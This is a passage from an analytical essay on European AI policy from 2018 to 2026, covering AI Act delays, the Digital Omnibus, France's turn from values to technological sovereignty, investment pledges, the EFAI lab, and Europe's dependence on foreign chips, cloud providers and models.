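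According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI built into products such as machinery will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The official reason was partly that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. That is a fair reason, but the delay also means that people turned down for a job or a loan by an AI system must wait longer for the law's protection.

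*Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the law keeps its risk-based structure. Legislators added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, after a scandal involving the chatbot Grok. They did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The outcome is nearly the reverse of what France wanted in 2023, because Europe now regulates the models while most of its rules for high-risk uses have yet to take effect.

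A second proposal, on privacy and data, is still not law. It would amend the GDPR, which Macron had held up in 2018 as proof that Europe could lead. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' position on 21 October 2026, and the governments must now agree on a text with the Parliament. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but make it simpler to train AI. Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) reported that industry found the wider programme too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

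### Did France weaken the values it had invoked?

In 2018 Macron objected to private companies making society's choices about AI. Five years later his government proposed that companies write their own codes for the most important AI models, with no penalties at first. This was close to the American arrangement he had criticised, and it contradicted the draft France had circulated in 2022. His 2018 promise about private companies' algorithms was vague enough to leave some room for this position, but his speeches that year suggested that France would oppose such a proposal.

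He replies that rules protect little if Europe has no producers. If the cost of complying ruins the few European developers, Europeans will depend on foreign models whatever the law requires. This argument is serious and follows from his original thesis, but it depends on the rules being expensive enough to ruin developers, and the evidence since then is against him. In July 2025 Mistral agreed to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. Mistral has continued to release models, though it may have lost time and money that American competitors could spare more easily.

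The reply is a much weaker defence of France's position on policing. In 2023 the European Parliament had voted to ban live facial recognition in public places altogether. The final law lets police use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority. The law does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company does the work. In January 2025 the journalists' group Investigate Europe reported, using minutes of closed meetings, that France had led the push for wider exceptions. Other governments also supported them.

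France could reasonably argue that national security is a national responsibility under the EU treaties, and that police need modern tools after the terrorist attacks the country has suffered. Its 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed software to detect things such as abandoned bags and crowd surges on camera footage, but excluded facial recognition. But these security arguments have little to do with whether Europe can produce AI. Macron had distinguished Europe from China by its regard for individual freedom. By that standard, an exemption for the state's security services weakens his thesis more than lighter rules for Mistral would have, because it removes the law's limits where a government has the most power over people.

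## Whether Europe has the means to follow its own path

In 2018 Macron wanted Europe to build AI so that Europeans could live by their own values. From 2024 he and other European leaders talked more about technological sovereignty, the ability to choose, run and control technology without depending on foreign suppliers. The two aims overlap, but sovereignty is much more expensive, and most doubts about the third way are now about whether Europe can pay for that sovereignty.

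### From values to sovereignty

The change was already visible in the work of the AI Commission, a group of experts appointed by Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne in September 2023. The economist Philippe Aghion and the former telecoms executive Anne Bouverot led it, and Mistral's Arthur Mensch was a member. In its March 2024 report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, the commission asked the state to spend about 27 billion euros over five years. It also wanted France and Europe to become a major centre for compute, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Macron had presented privacy rules as a European strength in 2018, but the commission wanted to drop some of the permissions researchers need to use health data.

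Macron called for a European model of AI again in August 2024. In February 2025 he and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris. On the eve of the summit, Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment pledges for AI in France. He compared them to Stargate, a 500-billion-dollar American data centre project, and the comparison is fair if one adjusts for population.

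About 60 countries, including India and China, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government thought the text was vague on global governance and weak on national security. Macron had placed Europe between the United States and China in 2018, and now China had signed his text while the United States, Europe's main military ally, had rejected it. China gave up nothing by signing, though, because the declaration was not binding.

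At a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, Macron said Europe should not be a "vassal" of American and Chinese technology companies. He also wanted public bodies to favour European products, an idea from the Villani report that France had hardly used. European companies announced about 12 billion euros of investment at the summit, and the two governments asked for the delay to the AI Act.

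Macron returned to the theme of values at the next AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. He denied that Europe was "blindly focused on regulation" and called it a safe space for innovation. He also argued for protecting children online and praised India for developing small, task-specific models that can run on a phone. The American delegation said at the summit that it rejected global governance of AI altogether.

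Later in 2026 the European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package, with proposed laws on chips and on cloud and AI infrastructure. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, justifying this policy in December. She said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should therefore invest where "the risks of dependency are the greatest".

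She was speaking at the Tech Creators summit, which Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, held at the Élysée, the French president's residence, on 2 December 2026. The summit's joint text was the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). The 2025 Paris declaration had been about "people and the planet".

The argument has shifted from values, which concern what kind of AI Europe should build, to sovereignty, which concerns only who should control it. A European company's chatbot could collect as much personal data as an American one and still be sovereign. The best defence of the shift is that Europe can't insist on its preferences if a foreign government can cut off the supply. European leaders have not dropped the values. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports the Commission's promise that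 products developed with its new data centres will follow EU standards on data protection, safety and ethics. But the values have become conditions attached to an industrial policy, and most of the effort goes into the industry.

### What Europe announced in 2026

At the Élysée, eight companies committed to joint projects: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, will work with Mistral on European computing capacity for advanced models. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML plan large centres to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots. BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop models for vehicle design and safety simulations, and Airbus and Mistral will work on low-emission aircraft.

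The French presidency estimated that the projects could add up to 150 billion euros a year to European output by 2030–2035, or roughly 0.8% of the EU's current GDP. Yehaiten (2026) pointed out in *Intelligence artificielle* that this is only a projection. It also comes from the summit's host. A further 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over 3 billion euros in total, which is a more concrete figure.

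On the same day, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes its field as research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. The laboratory will look "beyond large language models" and publish its work openly. Its first phase has more than 1 billion euros, including 800 million committed over five years by private partners such as Schwarz Digits, a German technology company, and the American chipmaker AMD. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

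Two larger programmes were already under way. In July the Commission offered 10 billion euros of public money for seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and hoped to attract another 20 billion from companies. In September, *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reported that 19 EU countries had started a joint industrial AI project worth over 10 billion euros. The project uses the exception to state aid rules that French senators had asked for in 2019.

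### How the sums compare

| Plan | Billion euros | Whose money, and over what period |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Humanity (2018) | 1.5 | French state, five years |
| AI Commission's proposal (2024) | 27 | French state, five years, never adopted in full |
| Paris summit pledges (2025) | 109 | Mostly foreign investors, no common deadline |
| SoftBank's data centres in France (2026) | up to 75 | Japanese company, in phases |
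| EU gigafactories (2026) | 30 | 10 public, 20 hoped for from companies |
| EFAI (2026) | over 1 | Public and private, first phase |
| Four American companies | about 650 | Their own capital spending, 2026 alone |

The last figure comes from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Amazon plans to spend about 220 billion dollars this year, Alphabet up to 205 billion, Microsoft about 170 billion and Meta up to 145 billion. That makes 740 billion dollars, or about 650 billion euros. Not all of it is for AI, and much of it will go to data centres outside the United States, some of them in Europe.

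The 2018 French strategy came to about 0.3 billion euros a year over five years. The four companies together spend more than 2,000 times as much each year. Comparing a government's research budget with private construction is a little unfair. The 2025 pledges are a closer comparison because they were also mainly for data centres, and they equal about two months of the four companies' spending.

Most of the pledged money was foreign. The United Arab Emirates promised 30 to 50 billion euros, the Canadian asset manager Brookfield 20 billion, the British company Fluidstack 10 billion and Amazon 6 billion. Together, these four pledges make up between 60% and 80% of the total. Most of the money pledged in 2026 was also foreign. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that companies had pledged 93 billion euros at that year's Choose France summit, most of it for a plan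 by Japan's SoftBank to build 5 gigawatts of data centres. Such pledges are easier to make than to carry out, and SoftBank's first phase covers only about 45 billion of the 75 billion it pledged.

EFAI looks tiny by this measure, but its computing power is more respectable. The seven countries plan to give it access to 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for one hour. That equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop, roughly a ninth of one gigafactory. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training of its V3 model in 2024, and Meta about 31 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model. EFAI could therefore do several large training runs a year, although the companies' figures leave out the failed experiments that come before a successful run. This would be enough computing power for serious research, but not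 for serving millions of users as well.

Some of the founders and scientists Europe most needs think all this is too little. In The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), an open letter of 15 October, 59 of them complained of "featherweight budgets" and asked for a dedicated AI allocation in the EU's 2028–2034 budget, arguing that whatever governments leave out now will not exist before 2035. Stanciuc's *'Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution', 59 tech leaders warn* (2026) lists Yann LeCun and the heads of ElevenLabs, Lovable and DeepL among the signatories. They would benefit from such a budget, but their comparison with American spending could still be right. The day after the Tech Creators summit, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported a similar appeal from the president.

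### Where Europe depends on others

According to the dependence critique, an independent European path is an illusion because Europe lacks too much of what is needed to build AI. This claim is easiest to judge one layer of the AI stack at a time.

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. A large part of a European gigafactory's budget will probably go to an American supplier. Washington can also decide who may buy them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries, including Poland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect, but it showed that even allies cannot count on unlimited supplies.

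The five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American, according to a Commission report sent to the European Parliament in June 2026. The report, which ABC News quotes, warned of foreign access to data and of "risks to service continuity". Both risks are plausible. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court itself.

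Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and Chinese companies make the strongest ones that anyone can download. Mistral, the leading European developer, is behind both groups. ABC News names OpenAI and DeepSeek as rivals that Mistral has not kept pace with. Mistral may trail American companies because it has less money, but that is a weaker explanation for why it trails DeepSeek, which trained V3 under American export restrictions and with about a tenth of the chip time that Meta used for Llama 3.1.

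Europe also spreads its effort thinly. For *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*, Kostanic (2026) interviewed Piotr Sankowski, a Polish computer scientist who signed the open letter and blames national silos. EFAI is partly an answer to this problem, and Sankowski sits on its advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Seven countries sharing one laboratory is progress, but nothing obliges them to give up their national projects.

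In September 2026 Mistral raised 3 billion euros at a valuation above 21 billion, in Europe's largest technology equity round (Mistral, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*). Samsung of South Korea led the round, and the Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). *Mistral raises €3bn at a valuation of €21bn* (Kitson 2026) lists the investment firm PSG Equity as the other backer. A year earlier ASML had invested 1.3 billion euros and become the largest shareholder. Europe's best-known AI company therefore has a European industrial shareholder and some European public money, but it needed an Asian company to lead its biggest round.

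SoftBank's plan works out at about 15 billion euros per gigawatt. At that rate, Mistral could build some 200 megawatts if it spent its entire 3 billion euro round on data centres. The open letter's remedy is to steer European pension funds and insurers into growing companies. Europe has the savings, but its governments have been trying since 2015 to create a single market for capital and have not finished it.

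Weakness in one layer also worsens the others. A company with less capital rents fewer chips and trains weaker models, so it attracts fewer customers and then finds it harder to raise capital. Electricity can also cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China. France is better placed than most of its neighbours because of its nuclear power stations, which is one reason foreign investors chose it.

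### How much does the dependence matter?

Most supporters of the third way accept much of this but say Europe doesn't need to own everything. Part of their argument is that Europe has other partners. India co-chaired the Paris summit with France, and the money comes from Canada, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf. Having several suppliers puts a country in a stronger position than having one, even if it makes nothing itself.

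Partnership with countries such as the United Arab Emirates serves Europe's aim of sovereignty better than its aim of defending its values. Macron objected to the Chinese model because of its government's attitude to individual freedom, and the United Arab Emirates is not a democracy either. French law applies to a data centre in France whoever paid for it, so an Emirati investor can't decide how Europe uses AI. But the owners can decide who rents the computers, and at what price. Most of these partners also buy their AI chips from the same American companies as Europe does, so partnership brings in money but usually doesn't give Europe another source of chips.

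Open models address a different part of the critique. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces), so a hospital or ministry can run a model on its own machines, where nobody abroad can switch it off or read the data. Mistral has made this control its main selling point, and EFAI's commitment to open science has the same rationale.

But a European buyer who only wants these protections can get them from a better Chinese open model. The buyer would still inherit whatever the Chinese developer taught the model to say about politics, and would have no right to the next version if the developer stopped releasing its models openly. Europeans can retrain an open model to correct some of what it was taught, but doing this well takes skilled researchers and a fair amount of compute, though much less than building a leading model from scratch. Open models therefore make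 an independent path cheaper, but they also weaken the commercial case for a European champion.

The eight companies at the Élysée were betting on industrial AI. Airbus and Siemens have engineering data that OpenAI cannot collect from the internet, and a model that simulates crash tests does not need the general abilities of a chatbot. Industrial AI is probably Europe's best commercial opportunity. It fits the small, specialised models that Macron praised in Delhi and resembles Villani's advice to concentrate on a few sectors. But it leaves out most of what worried Macron in 2018. The choices about privacy, work and democracy arise mainly in products that the public uses, such as chatbots and search engines, and success in industrial AI will not change who makes those. Industrial companies may also build their tools on foreign general-purpose models, which would make them dependent on foreign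 suppliers.

Europe's strongest leverage is ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Nvidia depends on TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines. If Washington cut off Europe's supply of chips, the Dutch government could in principle hold back machines and spare parts.

The threat to withhold ASML's machines has limits. The machines contain American parts, including the light source, which gives Washington leverage over ASML too. The Dutch government has blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019, under American pressure. An embargo would also hurt Europe, because it buys the chips that the machines make. Factories could keep running for some time on the machines they already have. ASML therefore gives Europe a way to deter an extreme move by the United States, and perhaps a stronger position in negotiations,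 but it doesn't supply Europe with chips.

The remaining argument is that control matters more than ownership, and France has tested it in cloud computing. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, offers Google's cloud technology from data centres in France and obtained the SecNumCloud label in December 2025. French staff run the service, and Google has no access to customers' data. This meets the objection about American courts and intelligence services at a much lower cost than building a rival to Google. It only partly meets the objection about supply, because Google could stop sending updates, which would gradually leave the service outdated and unsafe.

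On this view, a European government should ask how quickly it could replace each supplier and what would happen in the meantime. The Health Data Hub's move away from Microsoft will take more than a year, even with a French host ready to take over. A ministry that uses an open model could probably switch to another in weeks or months. Advanced chips have no substitute at a comparable scale, and building a gigafactory with Nvidia processors will not create one. Europe could cope with losing access to models much better than with losing access to chips, yet much of the money it has announced will buy more chips from the same suppliers.
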